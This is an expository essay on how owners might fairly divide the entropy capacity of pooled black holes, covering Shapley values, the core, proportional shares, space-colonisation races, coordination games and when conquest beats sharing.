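Under the square law, owners who simply want more capacity can all gain from pooling, but they have to agree on how to divide it. *Fair Division of Black-Hole Negentropy* (Dai 2009) uses this problem to introduce cooperative game theory. Dai imagined a civilization in which each member i owns a mass m_i of matter. In units where a black hole of mass 1 has a capacity of 1, the civilization can produce at most (m_1 + m_2 + …)² units of entropy over its whole history. It reaches that maximum only if everyone eventually puts their matter into a common hole. Dai asked how the members could divide the total fairly.

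### Alice and Bob

One of Dai's readers considered a case where Alice has 3 units of matter and Bob has 2. Apart, they have capacities of 9 and 4. Together they have 25, a surplus of 12. If Alice commits her matter first, she adds 9 and Bob then adds 16. If Bob goes first, he adds 4 and Alice then adds 21. If both demanded what they add by joining last, their demands would total 37, more than the 25 available. Another reader thought that organizations could fail over disputes like this, in which every member claims to be the "critical final ingredient".

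Dai's solution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It gives each member the average amount they add to the group over all orders of joining. Alice gets (9 + 21)/2 = 15 and Bob gets (4 + 16)/2 = 10. Each gains 6 compared with staying apart, so they split the surplus equally.

Shapley derived this rule from four conditions, which Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, sets out:

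- The shares add up to the total.
- Two members who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- A member who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If the members take part in two separate ventures, each member's share of the combined output is the sum of his or her shares in the two.

Only the Shapley value meets all four conditions. The condition about separate ventures, called additivity, has the weakest moral appeal. Serrano regards it as a way to keep the calculation simple, and Dai had doubts about it too. But H. P. Young showed in 1985 that additivity isn't needed. He replaced it and the condition about members who add nothing with a requirement that a member's share depend only on what that member adds to each group, and the Shapley value was still the only rule that qualified.

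Bargaining can produce the same shares. Serrano describes a procedure in which a randomly chosen person proposes a division. In its simplest version, a proposer whose offer is refused leaves with nothing, and the others continue without that person's matter. If Alice proposes, she offers Bob the 4 he could have on his own and keeps 21. If Bob proposes, he offers Alice the 9 she could have on her own and keeps 16. Each is equally likely to propose, so on average Alice gets 15 and Bob gets 10.

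### Any number of owners

Let M be the total mass. Expanding M² gives a term m_i² for each owner and a term 2m_i m_j for each pair of owners. Owner i adds m_i² whatever the order of joining. A pair's term appears only when the later of the two joins. Each of them is the later one in half of all orders, so each gets m_i m_j on average. Owner i's share is therefore

m_i² + m_i × (everyone else's matter) = m_i M

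*Representation and complexity*, a set of lecture notes, derives the equal split from Shapley's conditions. It treats each pair's term as a separate game. The two members of the pair are interchangeable in that game, so they get equal shares, while everyone else adds nothing and so gets nothing. By additivity, an owner's total share is the sum of their shares in these games.

Suppose Carol, who has 1 unit of matter, joins Alice and Bob.

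| | Alice | Bob | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matter | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Capacity alone | 9 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| Half of each pair's term | 9 | 8 | 5 | 22 |
| Share of the common hole | 18 | 12 | 6 | 36 |
| Share ÷ capacity alone | 2 | 3 | 6 | |

Carol's arrival raises Alice's share from 15 to 18 and Bob's from 10 to 12, so both have reason to welcome her. Every unit of matter earns M, the total pooled mass, whoever owns it. One reader suggested running the hole like a publicly traded company, with shares issued in proportion to the mass each owner contributes. Under the square law, this would give each owner exactly their Shapley value.

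An owner with a fraction x of the matter gets 1/x times as much by pooling as alone. Small owners therefore gain the most proportionally, but they may add little to the total. If one owner has 90 per cent of the matter and a hundred others have 0.1 per cent each, pooling gives each small owner 1,000 times as much. The large owner gets only 11 per cent more, and total capacity rises by 23 per cent.

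The gains also depend heavily on the exponent p. If N equal owners pool, each gets N^(p − 1) times as much as it would alone. The table compares the square law with two exponents from earlier sections (4/3 for research and 1.25 for delivering heat to a black hole by a deadline).

| Exponent p | 2 equal owners | 10 equal owners | 1,000 equal owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 2 | × 10 | × 1,000 |
| 4/3 | × 1.26 | × 2.15 | × 10 |
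| 1.25 | × 1.19 | × 1.78 | × 5.6 |

These figures assume that the owners have no large natural hole to use and, for research, that they cannot simply exchange designs.

### Why no group gains by leaving

Some owners may still reject a fair division if they can do better on their own. The core is the set of divisions that no subgroup could improve on by leaving. Alice can get 9 alone and Bob can get 4, so the core contains every division of the 25 units that gives Alice between 9 and 21.

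Some games have an empty core, even though combining never reduces output. Suppose three owners each have enough material for half a telescope. Any two can build one telescope, and all three together can also build only one. If all three share the observing time equally, two of them can leave, build the telescope themselves and take half the time each. The owner left out can then offer one of those two 60 per cent to join them instead, and any new division can be upset in the same way. Serrano's example of a majority vote among three people has the same structure.

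The telescope builders' problem is that the second owner to join adds a whole telescope and the third adds nothing. In a *convex* game, what a member adds never falls as the group grows. Strass (2026) notes in the lecture slides *Cooperative Games* that every convex game is superadditive, but some superadditive games are not convex. The telescope game is one of these. Dai's game is convex because an owner with mass m who joins a group with total mass C raises its capacity by m² + 2mC, which grows with C. The game would also be convex with any other exponent above 1, or with a fixed overhead followed by proportional returns.

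Shapley (1971) proved in *Cores of convex games* that the core of a convex game is never empty. If the owners join one at a time, in any order, and each is paid what he or she adds, the resulting division is in the core. When a member of any sub-group joins, the sub-group's earlier joiners are already present, perhaps with some outsiders. By convexity, the member adds at least as much as he or she would have added without the outsiders, so the sub-group receives at least as much in total as it could produce alone. The Shapley value averages these payments over all orders, so it is also in the core. Shapley also showed that it is the centre of gravity of the core's corners. For Alice and Bob, one corner gives Alice 9 and Bob 16, and the other gives Alice 21 and Bob 4. The Shapley value is halfway between them, with 15 for Alice and 10 for Bob.

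Under the square law, a sub-group with mass s gets sM if it stays and s² if it leaves, so it loses s(M − s) by leaving. If Alice and Carol left Bob, they would have 16 units between them instead of 24. Drange proves a more general result in *Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, for games in which the value comes from links between pairs. Under the Shapley value, a group that leaves loses half the value of all the links between its members and the others. It can therefore gain by leaving only if some of those links have negative value. Under the square law, the link between i and j is worth 2m_i m_j, which is never negative.

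### Cubic returns

A reader asked whether the Shapley value always divides capacity in proportion to mass. Dai answered that it does not, and gave cubic returns as a counterexample. If capacity were the cube of mass, Alice would have 27 alone, Bob would have 8 alone, and together they would have 125. The Shapley value splits the surplus of 90 equally, so Alice gets 72 and Bob gets 53. In proportion to mass, Alice would get 75 and Bob would get 50.

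| Exponent p | Alice and Bob apart | Together | Shapley shares | Proportional shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 3.95 and 2.38 | 7.48 | 4.52 and 2.95 | 4.49 and 2.99 |
| 2 | 9 and 4 | 25 | 15 and 10 | 15 and 10 |
| 3 | 27 and 8 | 125 | 72 and 53 | 75 and 50 |
| 4 | 81 and 16 | 625 | 345 and 280 | 375 and 250 |

The Shapley value gives the larger owner slightly more than a proportional share when the exponent is between 1 and 2. At high exponents, the shares move towards equality because neither owner can produce much alone.

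Another reader worked out exactly when the two methods agree. Let u(x) be the capacity of a mass x. With two owners, who have masses A and B, the shares are equal under both methods if

u(A) − u(B) = u(A + B) × (A − B)/(A + B)

Differentiating with respect to B and then setting B to zero gives u′(A) = 2u(A)/A − u′(0). The only solutions have the form u(x) = cx + dx², where c and d are constants. The reader said Dai had "got lucky" with his example. The same form covers owners who share free access to a natural hole of mass H, because adding x to the hole raises its capacity by 2Hx + x². Both methods would therefore also give these owners shares in proportion to their matter.

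Dai based his case for the Shapley value on *equal impact*, a condition he found in a book by the economist Hervé Moulin. It requires that Alice lose as much from Bob's absence as Bob loses from hers. With cubic returns and Shapley shares, Alice would fall from 72 to 27 without Bob, and Bob would fall from 53 to 8 without Alice, so both would lose 45. With proportional shares, Alice would lose 48 and Bob only 42, so Bob could complain that Alice gets more out of the arrangement than he does. But he would still lose by leaving, so stability doesn't favour either method. Proportional shares are in the core whenever the exponent is at least 1, because a bigger stock then yields at least as much per unit as a smaller one.

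### Moving matter between owners

Dai was not sure that equal impact was essential to fairness, and he soon found a reason to doubt the Shapley value. Under some returns, owners can increase their combined share by transferring matter to one another before the division. With cubic returns and stocks of 3, 2 and 1, Alice gets 102, Bob 74 and Carol 40. If Alice first gives Carol 1 unit, all three have 2 units and get 72 each. This raises Alice and Carol's combined share from 142 to 144 and lowers Bob's from 74 to 72. Carol can then compensate Alice privately.

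Alice could also gain without a partner by registering her 3 units under three different names. If only she and Bob are present, the Shapley value then assigns 26 to each name. Her total rises from 72 to 78, which is more than the 75 she would get in proportion to mass. At exponents between 1 and 2, owners gain by merging instead. With an exponent of 1.5, three owners with 1 unit each would get 1.73 each, or 3.46 for any two of them. If two of them merged before the division, they would get 3.51. Splitting and merging make no difference only when returns combine a linear and a quadratic part.

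Proportional shares are immune to all of this, since a group's share depends only on its total mass. A reader replied that it was straightforward to prove that no other method is immune, provided that someone who contributes nothing gets nothing. *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) proves a general version of this result. It considers rules that divide the full amount among three or more people, never give anyone a negative share, and give nothing to those who hold nothing. Such a rule must be proportional if no group can change its combined share by moving holdings among its members. The result holds even if only transfers between two people are ruled out. The theorem also covers cases where the amount to be divided depends on the sum of the holdings, as it does for a black hole.

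Their paper uses bankruptcy to show how an appealing rule can fail. A firm worth 6 owes its three creditors 1, 3 and 3. One well-known rule divides the money as equally as possible without paying any creditors more than they are owed, so they get 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If a creditor owed 3 transfers 1 unit of that claim to the smallest creditor, all three get 2, and the two who made the deal get a total of 4 instead of 3.5.

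Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, show that the Shapley value shares its weakness with every rule that treats players anonymously and depends only on what each group could produce. Under any such rule, players can sometimes gain by merging or by splitting, even in convex games. In one of their examples, three players can produce 1 each alone, 2 in any pair and, say, 6 together. Each gets a Shapley share of 2. If two of them merged, they would get 3.5 in total instead of 4, so someone who controlled both would gain by appearing as two players.

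This result does not apply to the proportional rule, because that rule also uses the amount of matter each owner has, which is not always available or relevant. One reader defended the Shapley value because it applies to any cooperative game, whereas a proportional rule requires someone to choose a measure of contribution first. Another asked whether shares should be proportional to the mass an owner contributes or to the negentropy. Under the square law, Alice and Bob get 15 and 10 in proportion to mass, but 17.3 and 7.7 in proportion to what they could produce alone. Dividing by solo output would also reward owners for gathering their matter under one name beforehand.

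Proportional shares seem the better choice when everyone contributes the same kind of matter, because owners can easily pass it around or register it under several names. Under the square law, the Shapley and proportional methods give the same shares. With an exponent of 1.25, they differ by only about 1 per cent for Alice and Bob, though the gap can be larger for someone who owns very little. An owner of 1 unit who pools with an owner of 99 would get 2.47 by Shapley and 3.16 in proportion to mass.

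### Who owns the hole?

The Shapley value is more useful when the contributions differ in kind. Suppose Alice owns a natural black hole of mass 1,000 and Bob owns 1 unit of matter. The hole's existing entropy is useless, so Alice has no usable capacity on her own, while Bob can get 1 unit of capacity by making a tiny hole. If he puts his matter into Alice's hole, its capacity rises by 1,001² − 1,000² = 2,001. Dividing this in proportion to mass would give Alice 1,999 and Bob 2. The Shapley value gives Alice 1,000 and Bob 1,001, because it splits equally the surplus of 2,000 over what Bob could get alone, which requires both of them. The core allows Bob anything from 1 to 2,001, so the division depends heavily on how well each of them bargains.

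Competition between hole owners shifts the gains to Bob. Suppose Carol has another hole of mass 1,000, too far from Alice's for anyone to combine the two, and Bob's matter can go into only one of them. Bob can choose between Alice and Carol, so the only division in the core gives him all 2,001 units. The Shapley value would give him about 1,334 and each hole owner about 333. That division is outside the core, because Bob and Alice would have only about 1,668 between them and could share 2,001 by leaving Carol out. The game is not convex, since a second hole adds nothing once Bob has access to the first.

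### What the model takes for granted

All these calculations assume that the owners can make binding agreements. They also assign each group a single number for what it can produce, regardless of what anyone else does. Serrano notes that the basic theory therefore assumes outsiders can't prevent a group from getting its payoff. A comment under Dai's post quotes an economics paper that suggests economists mostly use non-cooperative theory partly because of this assumption, since dealings between rival groups, such as unions and employers or competing companies, are central to economics.

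The assumption could easily fail for owners of matter. Suppose three owners have 1 unit each, and there are 4 unclaimed units nearby that the largest group will get. If all three cooperate, they have a capacity of 7² = 49, or 16.3 each. But if only two combine and take the unclaimed matter, they have 6² = 36, or 18 each, and the third has 1. Total capacity would then fall from 49 to 37. No division of the capacity of 49 gives every pair at least 36, so the core is empty despite the square law. What one owner can get alone also depends on whether the other two have combined.

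The model also assumes that owners can transfer output to one another without loss. Capacity for erasing bits fits this assumption quite well, because Alice can let Bob use some of hers. The owners may value capacity at different rates, but this doesn't affect the core as long as they all want more of it, because a sub-group gains by leaving only if it can give every member more units. Valuations do affect whether a division looks fair. Alice and Bob each gain 6 units from pooling, which takes Alice from 9 to 15 and Bob from 4 to 10. If both value capacity logarithmically, Bob's gain in value is almost twice Alice's.

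### Who owns the matter?

Dai asked why individuals should own matter. He wrote that without ownership, intuitions about fair division "would change drastically". The Shapley formula takes the masses m_i as given, so it cannot justify anyone's ownership of them.

Suppose Alice controls 3 units of matter, Bob controls 2 and Carol has none. If people own what they control, Carol adds nothing to any group and gets nothing. If all three have an equal claim to the matter, each in effect holds 5/3 units, and the same formula gives each 8.33.

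| Who owns the matter | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever controls it | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Everyone equally | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| Half by each principle | 11.67 | 9.17 | 4.17 |

The theorem about transfers doesn't rule out equal shares, because moving matter between people can't affect a rule that ignores how much they have. Ju and colleagues exclude equal division only by assuming that people with no holdings get nothing, which is the point in dispute. They also show that, without this assumption, every transfer-proof rule is a mixture of equal and proportional division if it gives equal shares to people with equal holdings, gives nobody a negative share, and lets nobody gain by giving holdings away. The table's last row is an example of such a mixture.

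Equal shares are stable only if those who control the matter cannot withdraw it. Alice and Bob would get 16.67 units between them under equal division, but 25 if they left Carol out. With only two owners, an equal split is in the core only if neither has more than about 71 per cent of the matter. If Alice had 4 units of matter and Bob had 1, she could get 16 alone, compared with 12.5 from an equal split. But if the matter belongs to everyone, Alice has no right to leave with it, so what she could do with it alone is no reason to give her a larger share.

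Whether equal claims should be counted by person or by group is also open to dispute. If Alice is a single person and Bob is a community of nine, equal shares per person give Alice 2.5 units and Bob's community 22.5. Private ownership gives Alice 15 and the community 10, or about 1.1 per member.

Pooling raises the stakes of such disputes. A unit of matter yields 1 unit of capacity on its own, but it entitles its owner to 1,000 units in a common hole of total mass 1,000. An error in the ownership records therefore deprives someone of 1,000 times as much capacity.

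## Would owners pool their resources or race to use them first?

So far, we have assumed that the owners already hold their matter and spend none of it on getting more. But most of the matter within reach has no owner yet. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled what might happen when colonists compete for it. He uses "oasis" to mean a place with concentrated resources, such as a star. A seed, which is a ship carrying whatever is needed to start a colony, lands at an oasis. The colony grows and eventually launches seeds of its own.

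### How a frontier selects for speed

Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in empty oases, so whoever lands first keeps the oasis. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that colonists want different things and colonies are free to act on those differences, and that the expansion lasts long enough for small differences in speed to add up. If one lineage averages 80 per cent of the speed of light and another averages 79, the faster one is 16 years ahead after 1,000 light-years and gets first choice of the oases along the way. After enough generations, everyone at the frontier descends from the colonists who moved fastest, whatever most colonists originally wanted.

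If a colony launches N seeds and must launch A for one to survive, it successfully delivers G = N/A seeds to the next oasis. The frontier settles at the highest average speed for which G is at least 1. If colonists could keep up with the frontier and still have two surviving offspring per colony, some could give up part of that growth to launch a little sooner or fly a little farther, and their descendants would pull ahead. The frontier is therefore stable only when colonists have no spare growth to give up, which means that on average exactly one of a colony's seeds survives, however many it launches.

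Sturdy seeds are extremely valuable under these conditions. If the risk of destruction per light-year is constant, halving it reduces A to its square root. A trillion ordinary seeds are therefore worth a million that are twice as sturdy, or a thousand that are four times as sturdy. Colonists at the frontier put everything into growth and seeds, and those who fall behind try to catch up instead of settling down. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". Such a wave of colonization could have passed through our region long ago, which he hoped would explain why astronomers see vast amounts of unused matter and no aliens.

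The model does not give the fraction of all resources that colonists burn. The results are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth, for instance if colonists use only the starlight that reaches them during the race, although the title suggests a large loss.

### Dai's reply

Dai thought the square law made Hanson's future unlikely. In a 2009 comment on his post about dividing negentropy, he wrote that an everyone-for-himself scenario would most likely not dominate the far future, and that there was less need for drastic policies to prevent one. He explained briefly in a later discussion that negentropy grows with the square of mass, so civilizations can create more moments of experience if they don't burn the commons, and "cooperation would dominate".

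The square law conflicts with an assumption that Hanson later made explicit in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008). The paper assumes few economies of scale across oases, so neighbouring colonies gain little by developing their resources together. Under the square law, a thousand equal owners could each get a thousand times as much capacity by pooling their resources.

However, the gain Dai describes matters only to owners who want capacity, and Hanson's model predicts that such owners will lose the race for new matter. Selection in that model favours colonists who want descendants near the frontier and place less value on anything that falls behind it. A black hole that absorbs entropy in one place for trillions of years does nothing to keep their seeds at the frontier.

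A common reply to Hanson is that patient owners can race now and pursue their other aims later, so they need not lose. A seed's instructions for what to do after the race would weigh almost nothing. Even if they slowed the seed by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years, far less than the random variation between voyages. Hanson agreed that patient colonists could compete as hard as anyone and use the oases behind the frontier afterwards, but thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The strategy also requires the race to end, as it would if cosmic expansion limits how far anyone can travel.

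Dai had also suggested in March 1998 that if rival regions felt pressure only at their borders, they might concentrate their resources there and leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay that way for long, but said somebody would have to work out a model to find out.

### A tipping point

Even when every owner wants capacity, they may not reach the outcome that would be best for all of them. Suppose N owners have equal stocks of mass m. Each can keep its stock, which yields m², or contribute it to a common hole. All N owners share the hole's yield equally, including those who contributed nothing, perhaps because nobody can keep them away from it. (Neither Dai nor Hanson analyses this game.)

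In units of m², an owner who contributes when j others do so gets (j + 1)²/N. An owner who keeps its stock gets 1 + j²/N. Contributing is better if

(2j + 1)/N > 1, or j > (N − 1)/2

With ten owners, the tipping point is 4.5:

| Other owners who contribute | Yield from contributing | Yield from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 9.1 |

It is stable for nobody to contribute and also for everyone to contribute, because an owner that changes its choice alone ends up with less. The first to contribute falls from 1 to 0.1, and the first to withdraw falls from 10 to 9.1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after the example of two hunters who could catch a deer together or a hare alone. However many owners there are, one that is unsure what the others will do should contribute only if it thinks each of them is more likely than not to contribute.

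Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, analyse a more general version. In a public goods game, each of n players can pay a fixed amount into a pool. The total grows by a factor r, and all n players share the result equally. Most models keep r constant. If it is below n, each player does best by paying nothing, whatever the others do. Hauert and McAvoy instead let r rise in a straight line, from r₁ with a single contributor to r_n when everyone contributes, which makes the pool's return quadratic. The tipping point is then

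k* = (n − 1)(n − r₁) / 2(r_n − r₁)

The black-hole game has r₁ = 1 and r_n = n, so k* = (n − 1)/2, as above.

Hauert and McAvoy point out that withdrawing above the tipping point is an act of spite, because it harms the player who withdraws but harms the others more. In the group of ten, the first owner to withdraw loses 0.9 and makes each of the others lose 1.9. An owner who cared mainly about its lead over the others might withdraw.

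At lower exponents, universal contribution stops being stable. If yields grow as m^1.25, ten owners who all contribute still get 1.78 each, compared with 1 each if they all keep their stocks. But the tenth owner to join adds only 2.2 to the common yield, and its share of that is 0.22, less than the 1 it gives up. Every owner does best by keeping its stock whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With ten owners, universal contribution is stable only if the exponent is above about 1.77.

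The problem disappears if only contributors share the output, in proportion to what they put in. An owner who contributes alongside j others then gets j + 1, while an owner who keeps its stock still gets 1. For any exponent above 1, an owner never loses by contributing, and gains if at least one other owner also contributes. Transport losses bring back a milder tipping point. If moving matter to the hole uses up half the matter, each contributor gets (j + 1)/4 and needs at least four partners to get more than 1.

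Owners who have to share equally could make conditional promises instead. Suppose each of the ten can pledge its stock on condition that at least six pledge. If fewer do, they all keep their stocks and get 1. If exactly six do, each of the six gets 3.6. Nobody can lose by pledging, as long as the owners can enforce the pledges.

### What the race uses up

Owners might also burn much of their matter in a race before they pool the rest. Dai later described a simple model of such a race, as part of an argument that the contest for space is not zero-sum. Two owners each hold half a galaxy and compete for a second galaxy by burning matter. Each gets a share in proportion to the amount it burns. If each chooses its best response to the other, each burns a quarter of a galaxy and they split the second galaxy evenly. They end with 0.75 galaxies each, but would have had 1 each if they had agreed to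 the same split without burning anything.

To add the square law to this model, suppose the owners know that they will eventually pool whatever they have left, and that each will receive a share in proportion to the mass it contributes. (The galaxies must be close enough for this.) Burning matter now also shrinks the common hole, so each owner burns only a sixth of a galaxy. If N owners start with equal parts of the first galaxy, they burn a total of (N − 1)/N galaxies when they will not pool and (N − 1)/(N + 1) when they will.

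| Number of owners | Galaxies burned if they will not pool | Galaxies burned if they will pool |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Expecting to pool later restrains two owners but has almost no effect on a hundred, because each of the hundred bears only a hundredth of the damage to the common hole. With that many owners, even a guaranteed agreement to pool later would not prevent a wasteful race first. This is a serious problem for Dai's 2009 reply.

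How wasteful the race would be depends on how much an owner can gain by putting more resources into it. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) shows that using more energy to launch probes brings quickly diminishing gains in speed. If a civilization turns a fraction f of its matter into probes and the rest into energy to launch them, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light.

| Matter converted per kilogram of probe | Speed, as a share of light speed | Delay behind light over a billion light-years |
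|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 86.6% | 155 million years |
| 9 kg | 99.5% | 5 million years |
| 99 kg | 99.995% | 50,000 years |

The delays ignore cosmic expansion. Dust and radiation also limit how fast a probe can safely go, and beyond that limit more energy is useless. By Sandberg's formula, the energy in one solar mass could launch 54,000 tonnes of probes towards each of the 10^22 stars within reach, at 96 per cent of the speed of light. His own figure is ten times smaller, apparently by mistake. He concludes that the matter burned to gain speed would be very small compared with what the probes could reach. In Dai's model, the owners' shares would then depend only weakly on how much they burn. If each share were proportional to the amount burned raised to the power 0.1, each of the two owners would burn only a fortieth of a galaxy.

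Sandberg notes that once rivals have reached the speed limit, each extra probe is like a lottery ticket for its target, so owners could still use up any amount of matter building more probes. Dai also expects the waste to come from sending more colony ships and warships rather than from making them faster.

The length of each voyage also matters, because selection needs many generations. Sandberg thinks a civilization could launch probes from one solar system to every galaxy it can reach, which would take few generations. Hanson assumes no seed can reliably and rapidly cover a million light-years in one voyage. Dai suggests a case in between, in which colonists can travel up to perhaps ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies and quickly use up a star by feeding it to small black holes. Colonies well behind the first probes would then still have new targets to compete for.

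Owners can still pool any matter that the race leaves unburned. If they burn a tenth of everything, one hole made from the rest has 81 per cent of the original capacity. If a thousand owners each keep an equal share of the rest, their total capacity is only 0.08 per cent of the original. Under the square law, failing to pool afterwards can waste far more capacity than the race itself. But the loss from burning is permanent, while owners who have kept their matter apart can still pool it as long as they remain within reach of one another.

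### Agreeing before the first launch

The competitors could reach an agreement before selection at the frontier acts, because they all begin near one star and the first colonists to leave have not been through any selection. Hanson says the crucial period for coordination begins when competitive colonization first becomes possible. While the home economy is growing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced ships after anyone who breaks the rules. It loses that advantage as growth slows.

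Colonists who leave at close to the speed of light soon become too hard to catch. If a rogue colonist leaves at 99 per cent of the speed of light and the authorities send a ship 100 years later at 99.9 per cent, the ship needs 11,000 years to catch up. Hanson argues that once enough colonists with different aims are moving away this fast, threats and rewards from the centre no longer work. In his earlier model, if losses in flight are constant, colonists at the frontier don't launch until growth at their oasis begins to slow. If the first colonists behave similarly, they will leave in earnest at about the time that the authorities lose the ability to overtake them.

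A united civilization would lose very little by waiting for an agreement. Sandberg calculates that, over a distance of a billion light-years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it increases speed by one part in a billion. Rivals might therefore all wait until their technology stops improving. But the group with the most resources can then beat the others to every target, so a weaker group has a reason to launch early and in secret.

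Owners who combine before launching would also do better in the race, with or without black holes. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources travels directly to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group would take 361 years to go there directly, but could arrive after 214 years if it first gathered matter from nearby stars. The speed gained from having more resources would draw owners into large coalitions, although those coalitions might then race one another.

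### Enforcement at a distance

An agreement made near one star must still hold when the parties are far apart. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so reporting a violation from one side to the other and getting a response could take 200,000 years. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* compares this to calling the police about a robbery and waiting three weeks for them to arrive. Sandberg thinks speed itself takes few resources, but he expects the ability to enforce coordination to disappear over large distances, so bad or missing ground rules at the start could cause major waste later.

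Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) suggests putting a superintelligent monitor on each probe to enforce the agreement. A central government can't easily punish violations after the fact, but a monitor on board could act without waiting for instructions. Error-correcting codes could keep copies of the monitor from drifting over many generations. The difficulty is then at launch, when every owner has to be sure that every probe carries a monitor, since a single secret launch could start the race. Owners also have to be sure that each monitor is loyal to the agreement rather than to its builder.

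Owners may also threaten to destroy their resources to get better terms. Sandberg notes that an owner able to convert matter into energy could burn its stock if an invader came, leaving the invader with a net loss. The threat protects what owners already have, but it also gives more reckless owners an advantage in bargaining.

Dai illustrates this with a game in which at most one of two players, A and B, can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and a loss for both at 0. A values B's victory at 2, but B values A's at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning and otherwise ruins both. If A passes, B has the same options, and if both pass, each has an even chance of winning. If A passed, B would press, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 1.5. A can therefore expect 1.2 from passing, 1.8 from pressing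 and 2 from surrendering, so it surrenders. Neither player presses the button, but the one who cares more about avoiding ruin gives up its chance of winning.

A single authority could prevent such threats and enforce contributions. Crawford defends a version of this idea in *Brightening the Skies* against the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who argued in 2020 that expansion into space risks totalitarian government and wars that destroy civilization. Crawford thinks institutions could reduce both risks, beginning with a stronger United Nations or a world space agency and eventually leading to federal government across planets.

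Deudney's second danger is also the main objection to a single authority. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects a strong world government to see independent colonies as a threat to its solutions for overpopulation, economic competition and drifting values, and to its leaders' status. It would want to ban colonization or control colonies tightly. His extreme case is a government that makes nearly all colonists share one standard personality for a million years, each preventing deviations in their neighbours, their descendants and their own future selves. Nobody could stop such a government from keeping the whole surplus that pooling creates.

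Pooling may require much less power than that. An authority has to control every launch to stop a race, but to get owners to contribute, it only has to control access to the hole and reward contributors in proportion to what they bring, which it can do from one place. The contributors then have to trust the authority to keep rewarding them, because they can't take their matter back out. They could deliver it in a hundred instalments, so that they would lose only one per cent of their stock if the rewards stopped. But an owner 50,000 light-years away who waited for each reward before sending the next instalment would need at least 10 million years to finish.

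## When do increasing returns favour conquest or a lottery over sharing?

An owner who doubts that others will keep an agreement might try to take the others' matter by force. Whether force is better than sharing depends on whether the superlinear step is from matter to capacity or from capacity to value. If capacity grows faster than matter and owners value capacity linearly, they do best by pooling their matter and dividing the output. If instead each owner's valuation rises faster than its share of the output, dividing the output reduces total value, and each owner would rather gamble on getting everything.

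### Fighting under the square law

Suppose two owners have equal stocks of mass m and value capacity linearly. Apart, each has m². If they pool, the common hole has a capacity of 4m², or 2m² each. If they fight with even odds, and the war destroys a fraction d of all the matter, the winner can build a hole with a capacity of (2m)²(1 − d)². Each owner can therefore expect

2m²(1 − d)²

This is less than 2m² if the war destroys anything, so war never beats an agreement that both sides keep. But war beats staying apart if d is below 1 − 1/√2 (about 0.29), which is also the largest share of mass that two equal merging black holes can lose. If capacity were proportional to mass, war would yield m(1 − d), which is worse than staying apart.

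Larger groups have even more reason to fight if they can't agree to share. The table shows the largest fraction of all the matter that a war could destroy and still be better, on average, than staying apart. These figures are for a war in which one winner takes whatever is left and every owner is equally likely to win.

| Equal owners | Exponent 2 | Exponent 4/3 | Exponent 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
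| 2 | 29% | 16% | 13% |
| 10 | 68% | 44% | 37% |
| 100 | 90% | 68% | 60% |

Under the square law, ten owners would each prefer a war that destroyed two thirds of everything to keeping their stocks apart, although sharing would give them ten times as much capacity as staying apart. This applies only to owners who care about average capacity. If they valued capacity by its square root, value would be proportional to matter, so they would never choose such a war.

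A much stronger owner might prefer conquest to sharing. Suppose one owner has 10 units of matter and the other has 1. The larger owner has a capacity of 100 alone and would get 110 from a proportional division of the common hole. If it could take the other's matter without a fight, it would have 121. If it had to fight but was certain to win, conquest would still be better for it than sharing as long as the fight destroyed less than about 4.7 per cent of their combined matter.

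The odds of victory are as important as the damage. If each owner's chance of winning equals its share of the matter, the larger owner wins ten times out of eleven and can expect 110 from a war that destroys nothing. Sharing the common hole would also give it 110, so any destruction makes sharing better. But if the odds follow the squares of the stocks, as in the earlier contest model with r = 2, the larger owner wins about 99 per cent of the time. It could then expect 112.7, more than its share, even from a war that destroyed 3 per cent of the matter.

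The two owners could still avoid that war, but the smaller would have to accept at most 8.3 of the 121 units, compared with 11 under proportional division. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, expects such bargains to reflect each side's power. He regrets that "might makes right" but sees no way to avoid it. The Shapley value also gives the smaller owner 11, but it does not account for what that owner could defend.

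### Why an agreement might fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when both could avoid the costs of war by settling beforehand. He imagines two people dividing $100. Instead of settling, they can each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with even odds. Each would gain $30 on average from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

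They may not reach such a split if they disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Sharing information would help, but both have reasons to exaggerate their strength to get a better deal.

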